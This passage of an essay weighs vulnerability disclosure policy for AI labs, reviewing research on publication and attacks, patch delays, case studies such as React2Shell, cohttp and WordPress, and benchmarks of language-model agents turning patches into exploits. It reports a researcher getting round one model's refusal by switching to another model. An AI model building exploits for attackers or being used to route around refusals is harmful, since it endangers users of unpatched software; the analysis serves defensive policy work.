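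The result for patches is shaky because it depends on what the statistical model adjusts for. When the model adjusted for time and location, patched flaws drew more attacks than public flaws without a patch. When it also accounted for how long each patch had been out, patches reduced attacks again. Publication increased attacks in every version of the model, but the size of the increase varied. In a simulation of a typical flaw, publication raised attacks only from about 5 a day to 5.2.

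Attackers targeted just 44 of the 328 flaws during those weeks, so a few popular flaws could have strongly influenced the results. The honeypots also measured attempts, not damage, and were unlikely to record an attack aimed at a particular company.

### Attacks that began in secret

If attackers are already using a flaw, publishing it can't cause the first attack. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for such cases in the records of Symantec, the antivirus company where they worked. The records covered program files that 11 million Windows computers had downloaded since February 2008, including harmful files that no one had yet identified as harmful.

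The researchers started with published flaws and identified malicious files that exploited them. Then they searched old download records for the same files. If a file appeared before the flaw was published, someone had been using the flaw in secret.

"Before We Knew It," a 2012 study of 11 million computers, found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were published. Nobody had previously linked 11 of them to such attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before publication, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After publication, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

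The upper figure compares two different measures. For the period before a flaw was published, Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files, and for the period after, they counted the times antivirus software detected one. They could also miss early attacks, because attackers often alter a file slightly for each victim and the altered copy no longer matches the one being searched for. Missing early attacks makes the later increase look bigger, and their search missed 24 of 31 secretly exploited flaws that Symantec's own analysts had reported.

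Still, the number of different malicious files also rose, by a factor of at least 183. The researchers doubted that this was all due to attackers repackaging the same exploit, and thought it more likely that many had built the exploit into other malicious programs. Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

But attackers already had working exploits for all 18 flaws, and those exploits then spread from a few attackers to many. When an AI lab is the first to find a flaw, there may be no exploit to spread. Publication also lets defenders detect attacks that had gone unnoticed for months, and the few victims of those attacks may be the ones with the most to lose. A count of attacks doesn't measure this benefit.

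### The same number of attacks, but sooner

Ransbotham and Mitra found in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* that attacks spread faster and further after full disclosure. A first attack also became more likely on any given day, but the total number of attacks stayed about the same. According to a Temple University summary of the paper, attackers used a fully disclosed flaw more intensively and stopped using it sooner.

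This looks like Schneier's curve, which gets higher but also falls earlier. That doesn't make the choice neutral, because early attacks are more likely to succeed, when fewer people have the patch. If half of users are unpatched after one month and a fifth after five months, an attack after one month is two and a half times as likely to succeed as an attack after five.

The effect of full disclosure was also larger when people were reporting many flaws. Ransbotham and Mitra thought attackers might be taking advantage of overloaded defenders. 2026 is a similar time, with twice as many flaws reported as the year before, but their data come from well before AI models were finding flaws.

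### How long users take to patch

The one-month and five-month figures in that example come from Kenna Security, which found that organisations take about a month after a patch comes out to fix half of their affected machines, and about five months to fix 80%. Of the 473 flaws that attackers exploited, 44% were in use within a month of the patch, including those exploited before it came out. A finder who withholds technical details for 30 days therefore protects many users during the most dangerous weeks, but about half of the machines are still exposed when the details come out.

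Patching speed varies widely between products. Across nearly 500 organisations, Kenna Security found that it took about 22 days to fix half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products, which often update themselves, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP software. For several vendors, fixing the next quarter of the flaws took years more. These organisations were all paying for a product that helps them decide what to patch, so others are probably slower.

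The problem doesn't seem to have gone away. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws in devices at the edge of a company's network, such as VPN gateways, which attackers can reach from the internet. Companies fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do it.

A fixed 30-day delay before publication is too long for some software and much too short for other software. A browser patch may reach almost all users within a week or two, while a factory controller may still be unpatched after three years. A lab could base the delay for each product on how quickly its users installed earlier patches, if the vendor will share those numbers.

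### When exploit code appears

Most published flaws never get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 flaws over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, or about 4%. The median time to publication of those exploits was two days, but a minority took so long that the mean was 91 days.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise reported that people develop and publish most exploits in the first week after the patch. At least in 2020, nobody was likely to read about a complicated flaw and build an exploit for it from scratch within two days. Many of these early exploits probably came from the finder, or from someone who had known about the flaw for a while. If so, the finder's choice about what to release matters a great deal in those first days.

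Attackers can act quickly once exploit code is public. Honeypots recorded attacks on a flaw in a Fortinet network device within six days of the release of exploit code for it, according to Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC*. But among Kenna's 473 exploited flaws, about a fifth were first attacked before the exploit code was public.

The totals in Kenna Security's later volume support the same conclusion. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of flaws, and attackers used 3.7%, but only 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore used about 20% of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of the rest, which makes public code a strong warning sign. Yet nearly two thirds of the flaws that attackers used had no known public exploit, so withholding code doesn't stop every attack.

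### Exploit code before or after the patch

Kenna's sixth volume also found that attacks arrived an average of 47 days earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. The seventh volume, which covered more flaws over a longer period, put the difference at 98 days. The difference grows the longer researchers track the flaws, so neither figure should be treated as a constant in a policy.

Kenna considered two ways in which early exploit code might help defenders, and its data supported neither. People took 63 days on average to fix their machines when the exploit came first and 53 days when the patch did, so the code did not seem to alarm them into acting sooner. Nor did it seem to help security companies write signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise an attack, because signatures came out sooner when the patch came first. If the code had helped, the earlier attacks might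 only have been earlier detections of attacks that would otherwise have gone unseen. But unseen attacks should have produced a burst of detections on the day a signature became available, and less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on that day.

That left the third explanation, that early code helps attackers. Kenna Security also found that exploited flaws with public code drew about 15 times as much attack activity as those without it, across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, the difference was nearly 30 times.

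The seventh volume's tests don't rule out every other explanation for the earlier attacks, although it says they do. The tests don't address the sixth volume's warning that some hidden difference between the flaws might be responsible. When an exploit comes out before a patch, there is usually a reason. The vendor may have ignored the finder, and such a vendor may also be slow to help its customers. Or a researcher may have caught and published an exploit that attackers were already using, in which case the attacks led to the publication.

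Still, nothing in the data shows defenders benefiting from exploit code published before a patch, which counts against publishing that early. The comparison is less informative about publishing code after a patch, which is the choice most AI labs face. Kenna bases its advice to wait longer after the patch mainly on how slowly people install it.

### Time-to-exploit has fallen below zero

Security companies often quote time-to-exploit, the average number of days between a patch and the first known attack. A negative number means that attacks began, on average, before a patch existed. Google's average was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). Breaker Rolfe (2024) reported in *Google Mandiant* that it had dropped from 32 days to five in 2023.

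Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out. Kutscher works at Mandiant, the Google company that investigates break-ins, and reports that attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant handled in 2025. The average of −7 covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used. A typical flaw is never attacked, so the figure does not mean, as people sometimes assume, that a typical flaw comes under attack a week before its patch.

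The average also combines flaws that attackers start using before a patch with those they start using afterward. Suppose attackers start using one flaw 58 days before its patch and three others 10 days after theirs. The average is −7 days, even though attackers started using three of the four flaws only after the patch. The finder's decision about what to publish could matter for those three, but attackers didn't need published details to use the fourth.

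Attackers used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 data before a patch existed, and 41 only afterwards (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, counted 100 flaws used before a patch in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, so the number has not been climbing. The average time to exploit may therefore have fallen because attackers reach patched flaws sooner or because secret attacks start longer before the patch, but the average alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

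VulnCheck instead measures the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue, which was about 24% for 2024 and 29% for 2025. The company compares the catalogue date with the date it added the flaw to its own list of exploited flaws. Since it can list a flaw only after someone reports an attack, it will miss some early attacks. But a flaw sometimes enters the catalogue after the vendor announces it, and an attack between the two dates then counts as one that came before publication.

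Publication can draw more attackers to a flaw that some are already exploiting. Help Net Security describes a 2025 flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a program companies use to share documents. At least two groups exploited it before the patch, and three more did afterwards. But many flaws don't attract attackers quickly. According to CPO Magazine's article on Mandiant's 2023 data, some are too hard to exploit even when the details are known, and others aren't valuable enough for experienced attackers to hurry.

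For AI labs, the negative average is mostly an argument for short embargoes, since attackers may already know about the flaw. If the lab found the flaw first, the −7 average doesn't apply, because no attackers were exploiting it before the patch.

### React2Shell

In late 2025, a researcher named Lachlan Davidson found a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The flaw, known as React2Shell, was in a part of React called React Server Components, and it let a stranger run commands on a website's server without logging in.

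| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 29 | Davidson reports the flaw privately to Meta, where React began. |
| November 30 to December 1 | Meta confirms it and prepares a fix. The React team starts working with hosting companies. |
| December 3 | React releases the patch and announces the flaw. Within hours, Amazon's security team sees attempts to exploit it, some by groups it links to China. |
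| December 4 | After a day of fake and broken exploits, a working one becomes public. |
| December 5 | CISA adds the flaw to its list of flaws under attack. |

The private disclosure went very well, with a fix ready two days after the report and public two days later. Then came the patch gap, the time between a fix's release and its installation. Website owners had only hours to install the fix before attacks began, while organisations normally take a month to fix half of their machines.

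In the SC Media commentary *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 blames a public proof of concept for attacks on more than 50 organisations within hours. But Amazon reported that many of the early attackers were using public code that didn't work, and that one spent almost an hour adjusting it against a live target.

The announcement and the patch were enough to start the first attempts, without a working public exploit. React is open source, so anyone could read what had changed. But attackers whose code was failing on December 3 could copy working code after December 4. Holding that code back for a few weeks would probably have spared some sites, though skilled groups would have gone ahead anyway. We can't tell how many of the 50 organisations would have been spared.

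McKee accepts that the public code was used in these attacks but still favours publishing. He argues that sophisticated attackers will write their own exploits, so secrecy mainly leaves defenders unable to test their systems. He also says AI can now turn a proof of concept into detection rules within seconds. Kenna found that signatures came out later when exploits came first, which weakens his case for publishing code before a patch. That finding doesn't settle whether to publish code after a patch, and it predates the AI tools McKee has in mind. But a lab would get most of the benefit he describes by sharing the code with security companies without publishing it.

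### Does publication cause the attacks?

The most obvious problem with these studies is that researchers and attackers are drawn to the same flaws. Both have good reason to work on a flaw that lets a stranger take over a popular server, and little reason to work on one that crashes an obscure image converter. Attackers would therefore target flaws with public exploits more often even if they never read the exploits. This must account for some of the gap between 20% and 2.6%, and some of Kenna's 15-fold difference.

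Attack counts from before and after publication are also hard to compare because sensors mostly detect attacks that someone has already described. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a month throughout. If sensors detect 1% of them before publication and 90% afterwards, recorded attacks rise from 1 a month to 90, although the number of attempts hasn't changed. Flaws with public exploit code can also appear to be attacked more than flaws without it, because a signature written from that code will catch everyone who copies it but may miss an attacker who wrote something different.

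Researchers can reduce this problem by saving traffic and searching it again later, when the attack patterns are known. McDaniel and colleagues did this with DScope, a system that listens for scanning and attacks across the internet, and worked out when attacks began on 63 flaws over two years. They concluded that coordinated disclosure works less well across different vendors than earlier research had suggested. But a system like this detects only attackers who try many addresses, so it would miss someone who used a secret flaw against one embassy.

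Comparing each flaw with itself over time, as Arora and colleagues did, removes differences such as how popular the product is, but it doesn't account for why a flaw became public when it did. If people publish a flaw because they have just noticed attacks on it, attacks will rise around the time of publication even if publication didn't cause the rise. The order of events is also weak evidence of cause. Exploit code usually comes out within days and most attacks take longer, so the code would often come first even if attackers ignored it.

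The best evidence that some attackers copy published exploits is that Slammer and some of the worms Culp complained about contained published code. This very likely still happens, since copying code is easier than writing it. So publishing a working exploit almost certainly causes some attacks, particularly by people who couldn't have written it. We don't have a trustworthy estimate of how many, but the figure of 15 times is probably far too high.

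Only some attackers are capable enough to do without published exploits, so the opposite reading, that publishing makes no difference, doesn't fit the evidence well either. The invented email example shows why free code keeps a flaw profitable long after most users have patched. But that example assumes the exploit is expensive to write. If a cheap AI model can write it, *C* is low whether or not the finder publishes anything.

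An AI lab could measure the effect of publication on attacks much better than anyone has so far. It could take patched flaws of similar severity and randomly choose whether to publish each proof of concept after 30 days or 90. Both delays would be cautious by present standards, so neither would be reckless toward users. If attackers used the flaws in one group more often or sooner, the difference in delay would be the likely reason.

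The main obstacle is that few flaws are ever exploited. With 2,000 flaws in each group and an exploitation rate of 1.4%, the lab would expect about 28 exploited flaws in each group. It could detect a doubling to 56, but a rise to 34 would be hard to tell from chance. Most of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported had no known patch, so it didn't yet have the 4,000 patched flaws the experiment would need. Several labs could pool their patched flaws for the experiment.

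## Whether withholding exploit code still slows attackers

When a maintainer releases a fix, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. The marginal value of detail is what a published write-up or exploit gives them beyond that, and it is all a finder can still withhold. Publishing an exploit on the day of the fix saves an attacker three weeks if building one from the fix takes that long, but only an afternoon if a model can build it in that time.

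### How a fix reveals a flaw

The fix for the photo program adds a check that a caption has no more than 200 characters. If the code is public, anyone who reads the change can see that the old version lacked the check. They can make a photo with a longer caption, open it in both versions, and confirm that only the old one crashes.

Commercial programs usually reach users as machine instructions without readable source code, so comparing versions takes more work. An attacker runs both versions through a disassembler, which turns a program back into a rough listing of its instructions. Another tool matches the parts that the two versions share and lists the rest. Many differences have nothing to do with the fix, because the tools that build programs rearrange the instructions each time. The attacker discards those differences, finds the check added in the new version, and works backwards to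 an input that would reach that check and fail it.

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues automated the last step of turning a patch into an exploit. Their system wrote a formula for the conditions an input must meet to reach the check the patch added and fail it, then used a solver to search for such an input. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes. Windows Update took about a day to reach 80% of machines, so the researchers warned that the first people to receive a patch could attack everyone still waiting for it.

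But Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a safety rule as an exploit, even if it only crashed the program. Their method also worked only on fixes that added a check. If the photo program's maintainer had instead reserved more memory for captions, the method would not have worked.

Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) replied that the system had automated only the quickest of five steps. A person still had to find the relevant differences, get an input to the faulty code through the rest of the program, turn the error into control of the machine, and adapt the result to each version of the target. Even so, the company expected someone to have a working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch. Skilled people could already write such exploits quickly by hand in 2008, and models let many more people write them for many more flaws.

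### What each piece of information adds

An early test suggested that written descriptions of flaws can help attackers who use language models. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a set of tools and 15 known flaws to exploit. With the public CVE descriptions, it exploited 87% of the flaws in at least one of five tries, at about $8.80 per successful exploit. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one flaw (7%). The study didn't test how much a description helps an attacker who also has the patch, as real attackers usually do.

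By early 2026, an AI agent could often find a flaw from its fix alone. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max only the fixes for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent triggered 56 of the flaws, and the average attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4. It only had to crash the kernel, not take control of it.

In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested the harder case, in which attackers see only compiled programs. They took 100 real flaws from 53 open-source projects, removed the source code and everything else that might give the flaw away, and gave agents the old and new versions of each program. To count as an exploit, an attack had to read a secret file on another machine running the old version. GPT-5.6 triggered the right flaw in 88 cases and produced a working exploit in 20, at an average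 of $28 and a little over two hours per case. Claude Opus 5 triggered 85 and exploited six. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, triggered 64 and exploited none.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured what a published proof of concept adds, which neither of the experiments above did. It tested agents on flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Every agent received the patch and a description, and half of the runs also included a proof of concept. The agents had to produce one component of an attack, such as code that writes a chosen value to a chosen place in memory.

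The table shows the best results from each comparison.

| Information added | What the agent already had | Success without it | Success with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The vulnerable program | 7% | 87% | Fang and colleagues |
| Patched version | The vulnerable program | 10% | 25% | Wijayadi and colleagues |
| Description | Both compiled versions | 24% | 20% | Wijayadi and colleagues |
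| Proof of concept, Linux | Patch and description | 56% | 92% | Jang and colleagues |
| Proof of concept, Windows | Patch and description | 5% | 40% | Jang and colleagues |

The drop from 24% to 20% is only two flaws out of 50, so it is probably chance. Still, a description of the flaw seems to add little for a strong model that has the patch. A proof of concept adds a lot, since agents without one in the kernel tests often crashed the machine but couldn't use the crash to take control.

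Jang and colleagues used models from early 2026. A newer model that can solve more of these tasks without a proof of concept gains less from seeing one, so the gap has probably narrowed since.

### cohttp

Sapphire Livingstone reported a flaw in cohttp, a toolkit for building web servers in the OCaml programming language. The flaw let a stranger read files outside the folder a server was meant to share. According to OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), the report arrived on August 11, 2026, and the developers posted their fix publicly for review on August 14. The official advisory came out on August 20.

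Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who worked on the fix, wrote that his website was receiving requests of the kind the flaw allows within about ten minutes of the fix being published. In a post quoted in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026), he took this as a sign that automated systems were monitoring public code. He may well be right, but scanners have tried this kind of attack on web servers for decades, so the timing of some requests could have been a coincidence.

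*AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy, who also found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed it. He knew there was something to find, whereas an attacker who follows rumours will waste time on false ones. But an attacker using a model needs little effort to check each false lead.

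Once someone knows about a flaw like this, exploiting it takes almost no work. Withholding a write-up after the fix became public would therefore have done almost nothing to slow attackers. Keeping the fix private until the new version was ready would have helped more, since attackers had six days to study the fix before the advisory told users what it was for. Many users had to wait even longer for a fixed package. In late August, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still marked the cohttp packages as vulnerable in every Debian release it listed.

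### WordPress

In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to take over WordPress, software that runs hundreds of millions of websites. He wanted the model to discover a new flaw rather than work one out from a fix, so he deleted the version history from the copy he gave it and told it not to compare the code with a patched version.

The model found a way to read a site's database without logging in, then took about four more hours to extend this to full control of the site. The whole search took just over ten hours and cost about $25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. Kues, who reported the flaw to WordPress, wrote that it took him much longer than four hours to understand what the model had built.

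WordPress released a fix on July 17 and, unusually, forced automatic updates. Searchlight published a warning and a tool for checking whether a site was vulnerable, but withheld the technical details so that people could update over the weekend. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) records the first suspicious probing at 23:29 UTC that day and the first clear attempt to attack a database 13 minutes later.

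Two other companies, Calif and Hacktron, reconstructed the full attack over the weekend, and exploit code soon appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) says that mass attacks were under way by July 19. Searchlight published its full account the next day.

Once others were publishing their accounts of the flaw, Searchlight protected few people by withholding its own, and it was right to stop. But the delay may have given some sites another day or so to update, which was useful because automatic updates were running. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) reported on July 20 that the attempts reaching decoy computers run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, were only testing for the flaw and didn't contain a working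 exploit. Some people who knew about the flaw therefore either couldn't exploit it yet or were still choosing targets.

### Does withholding now gain nothing?

Despite cases like these, withholding exploit code can still slow attackers, because they often get stuck between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Some people have concluded from these cases that withholding is pointless. They argue that a fix reveals the flaw, a model turns the fix into an exploit within hours, and attackers have such models, so hiding the details only keeps them from defenders. Each part of this argument is true for some flaws.

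Keeping source code closed no longer hides many flaws. In the compiled-program tests, the strongest agent recovered 88% of them. But those programs were fairly small, and in the kernel tests the best agent completed only one of 20 Windows tasks when given the patch and description. Jang and colleagues caution that the Windows and Linux tests differed in too many ways to attribute the low Windows score to the operating system.

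Software that runs only on a company's own servers is different, because outsiders never get the patch. But once the company has patched its servers, no vulnerable copies are left to attack, so there is little reason to keep the exploit secret.

Standard defences make a bigger difference. The compiled programs in the main test lacked several protections that modern software often has, such as shuffling where a program sits in memory. When Wijayadi and colleagues turned these protections on, GPT-5.6 exploited only two of the 20 flaws it had exploited before, although bad luck and technical failures caused part of the drop. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws within two hours each with standard defences off, and that success fell substantially with them on. In *ExploitBench*, Lee (2026) tested models on 41 flaws in V8, the well-defended part of the Chrome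 browser that runs code from websites, and found a sharp gap between public models and the strongest private ones.

The cost of an attempt affects which flaws are worth attacking. Running GPT-5.6 on each of the compiled programs cost $28, and it exploited one in five, so a working exploit cost about $140. In the earlier example, if the exploit cost $3,000, emailing malicious photos was profitable until 20% of users had the patch, and if it was free, until 80% did. At $140, the cutoff is about 77%, so making the exploit free by publishing it would barely matter.

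If standard defences cut the success rate to 2% at the same cost per attempt, an exploit would cost about $1,400. The attack would then stop being profitable once 52% of users had the patch, and publishing a free exploit would raise that threshold back to 80%. Withholding the exploit could therefore give people who are slow to update months more to install the patch. These figures are averages, and a model may be unable to exploit a particular flaw however much an attacker spends.

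Cost also limits how many flaws attackers can try. More than 100,000 flaws entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, and trying each one once at $28 would cost at least $2.8 million. A criminal group is more likely to choose a few popular products. But some kinds of flaw cost much less to try. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) describes a system that tests flaws in software written in languages such as Java and JavaScript for an average of $0.97 each, in about eight minutes.

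Attackers without strong models gain most from a finished exploit because they can run it without any model, while a weak model can't do much with a crash. Kimi K3 found many of the flaws in compiled programs but exploited none. In the kernel tests, even a proof of concept did little for weak models. With one, Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, went from completing none of the 25 Linux tasks to completing one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from seven to 19.

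Published exploits can also make small models better at writing exploits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, trained a small open model on exploits from a public archive. The quality of its drafts rose by more than 42%, and it rivalled some commercial models. However, another model judged the drafts by reading them, and nobody ran them to see if they worked. One more exploit would add almost nothing to a large archive, but a lab that published thousands might add a good deal.

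Developers' safeguards don't keep strong models away from attackers for long. Wijayadi and colleagues had special access with safeguards switched off, so an ordinary attacker would probably do worse with the same models. But Kues used an ordinary $200 subscription, and Madhavapeddy got around a refusal by changing models.

Withholding exploit code still slows some attackers when the flaw is hard to exploit and users are slow to patch. It does almost nothing to slow attacks on a simple flaw in a web server.

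### What defenders do with exploit code

The main reason to publish anyway, which McKee gave in SC Media, is that defenders can use the same code to test their systems and write detection rules. Elastic, a security software company, used the public WordPress exploits to write such rules.

Errata Security's 2008 article shows how withholding details can hinder defenders. The researchers who found the Windows flaw later used by the Blaster worm refused to publish any details. The article's author was then writing detection rules for a security product and couldn't write one for this flaw without knowing how it worked. The author's team first had to compare the patch with the old version and build their own exploit. Every security company that wanted to protect its customers had to do the same.

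A model can now do much of the work of building an exploit from a patch. If attackers can easily rebuild an exploit this way, so can security companies, and publishing the code saves them little effort. People who say that withholding code no longer slows attackers should therefore expect it to do less harm to defenders too. Publishing the code doesn't help a small business, which is unlikely to run an exploit against its own server. The business needs its security product to recognise the attack, and sharing the code privately with security companies is enough for that.

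Searchlight also helped site owners without publishing an exploit. Its checking tool let them find out whether they were vulnerable on the day of the patch, three days before the technical account came out. Attackers can learn something from a checker by running it against their own server and recording what it sends. But they still have to turn the harmless test into a working exploit, which is harder and took the model another four hours for WordPress.

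### Fixing quietly

A security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, so some maintainers release it among ordinary changes and either announce it weeks later or never mention it. They hope most users will have updated before attackers notice.

Models make quiet releases much less likely to work. In the compiled-program tests, the median update changed about 1,000 lines across 30 files, yet the best agent recovered 88% of the flaws without any description of them. The agents did know that each update contained a security fix, which a quiet release tries to hide. But an attacker who follows a popular program can have a model check every update for security fixes.

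A maintainer can also scramble the code to make versions harder to compare. Errata Security thought this might be worthwhile for a few critical flaws, but expected it to make patches buggier and start an arms race with the people who write comparison tools. Open-source projects can't do it without hiding the source.

Quiet fixes also make users less likely to update, as CISA warned, and attackers with a model may then understand the update better than the users it is meant to protect. It still makes sense for maintainers to write and test a fix privately for a short time, then publish the fix, the new version and the warning together. The cohttp developers would have denied attackers six days by doing this.

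### Should finders still wait 30 days after a patch?

Google's Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for the patch to reach users. On November 13, 2026, it dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Silvanovich calls treating the time from patch to exploit as zero "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", and writes that waiting to publish could put users at risk by "creating a false sense of secrecy".

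Anthropic still waits before publishing details of how to exploit a flaw, so that users have time to install the fix, but it has shortened its own wait from 45 days to 30. It may publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks, and later if the patch is unusually hard to install or the software is very widely used.

The two policies are more similar than they sound. Project Zero now publishes technical details a fixed number of days after it reports a flaw, regardless of when the patch comes out. The wait is 90 days today, and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The table shows how long users would have between the patch and the technical details.

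| Policy | Patch on day 10 | Patch on day 25 | Patch on day 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, before November 2026 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Project Zero, now | 80 days | 65 days | 5 days |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 50 days | 35 days | Details come out 25 days before the patch |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 20 days | 5 days | Details come out 55 days before the patch |
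| Anthropic, for reports from January 2027 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days, though some details may be out earlier |

Project Zero no longer promises a delay between patch and publication, but there will often be one until 2028. For now, users of a product that gets a quick patch will have longer to install it than they used to. A vendor can give its users more time by fixing the flaw sooner, which wasn't possible under the old rule.

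Project Zero also made the change for a practical reason. Its researchers now find several flaws a week in products where they used to find a few a year, and they had to negotiate with vendors over whether each one was fixed. A rule that counts from the report date doesn't require that agreement. Anthropic reports far more flaws than Project Zero, so it has more reason to want a rule that a computer can apply. But most of Anthropic's reports go to open-source projects, where a program can often detect when a fixed version is released.

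Silvanovich is probably right about the most capable attackers and simple flaws like the one in cohttp. But she gives no measurements, and the tests of hardened programs suggest that zero is a poor estimate for many of the targets Project Zero is known for, such as browsers and phones. She also offers no evidence that users put off patching because the details are still secret. Most people never read the details and don't know whether they are public.

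Anthropic's delay is worth keeping for working exploits, because it does defenders little harm if security companies can get the code privately. The delay is harder to justify for explanations of the flaw, because the patch usually reveals the cause and the best agent did no better with a written description than without one. On the day of the patch, a lab could publish the affected versions, the cause and a way to check for the flaw, and hold back only the exploit.

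The harder an exploit is to rebuild, the longer a lab should withhold its code. A lab can test the difficulty by giving only the patch to the strongest publicly available model. One attempt isn't enough, since GPT-5.6 exploited about 12% of a set of 20 compiled programs on a single try but 25% within three. At $28 a try, three attempts at each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by early November would cost about $430,000. If the model builds an exploit within a day, waiting 30 days will protect very few people. If it keeps failing, the lab has good reason to wait longer when users are slow to patch.

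## How often someone else finds the same flaw

Before a patch exists, a lab protects users mainly by keeping the flaw secret, which works only until someone else finds it. Security researchers call it rediscovery when two people find the same flaw independently. The lab can give the software's maintainer months to write a fix if rediscovery is rare, but if it usually happens within days, a long embargo mostly keeps users unaware of the danger.

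Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, is a famous example. It had existed for years when Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014 (Herr, Schneier and Morris, *Taking Stock*, 2017).

### Estimates from before AI

Rediscovery is hard to count because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. Researchers therefore mostly study the period between the first report and the patch, when a second finder will still report the flaw.

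In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins to answer Rescorla, who had assumed that rediscovery was rare enough to ignore. From 2002 through 2004, Microsoft credited outside finders with 182 flaws. Ozment confirmed that two or more finders had independently discovered 14 of them (7.7%). The true share was probably higher, since Microsoft may not have credited every finder and the count for each flaw stopped when its patch came out.

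People find the same flaws partly because they use similar tools and search the same small, security-critical parts of a program. They also look for whatever kinds of flaws are popular at the time. Between August and October 2004, people published 22 flaws in libraries that process images, so anyone who found a flaw in a photo program then should not have relied on nobody else noticing it. People who run the same AI model on the same popular software have even more in common.

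Herr and colleagues studied 2,679 mostly serious flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and found that 340 of them (12.7%) had more than one finder. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. They had first published higher rates for Chrome and Firefox but corrected them, partly because some Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice. OpenSSL's rate was 3.5%, but its records miss some cases, including Heartbleed, which had more than one finder but is credited to just one.

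Ablon and Bogart (2017) got a lower figure in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study of a private collection of more than 200 exploits. Other people found and disclosed 0.9% of the underlying flaws in a typical 90 days, 5.8% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

One reason for the difference is that the RAND exploits came from skilled people who had chosen which flaws to exploit and keep, while Herr and colleagues counted any serious flaw that people reported, including ones that were easy to find. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public, so its data would not include cases where a foreign intelligence agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret. Ablon acknowledged in a talk on the study that comparing several private collections would be better.

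The 5.8% may also be too low for the flaws RAND did study. About a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, which is a loss of about 17% a year if the rate was steady. Some of those flaws may have disappeared because developers happened to rewrite the code. But Herr and colleagues mention that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked. Five is a tiny sample, though these were the kind of flaws RAND wanted to study.

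### What these rates mean for an embargo

Suppose the chance of rediscovery is the same every day. If a fraction *r* of flaws are found again within *T* days, the chance that someone finds a particular flaw again within *t* days is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/*T*).

| Rate of rediscovery | Within 14 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% in a year | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Half in a year | 2.6% | 5.5% | 16% |
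| Half in 30 days | 28% | 50% | 87.5% |

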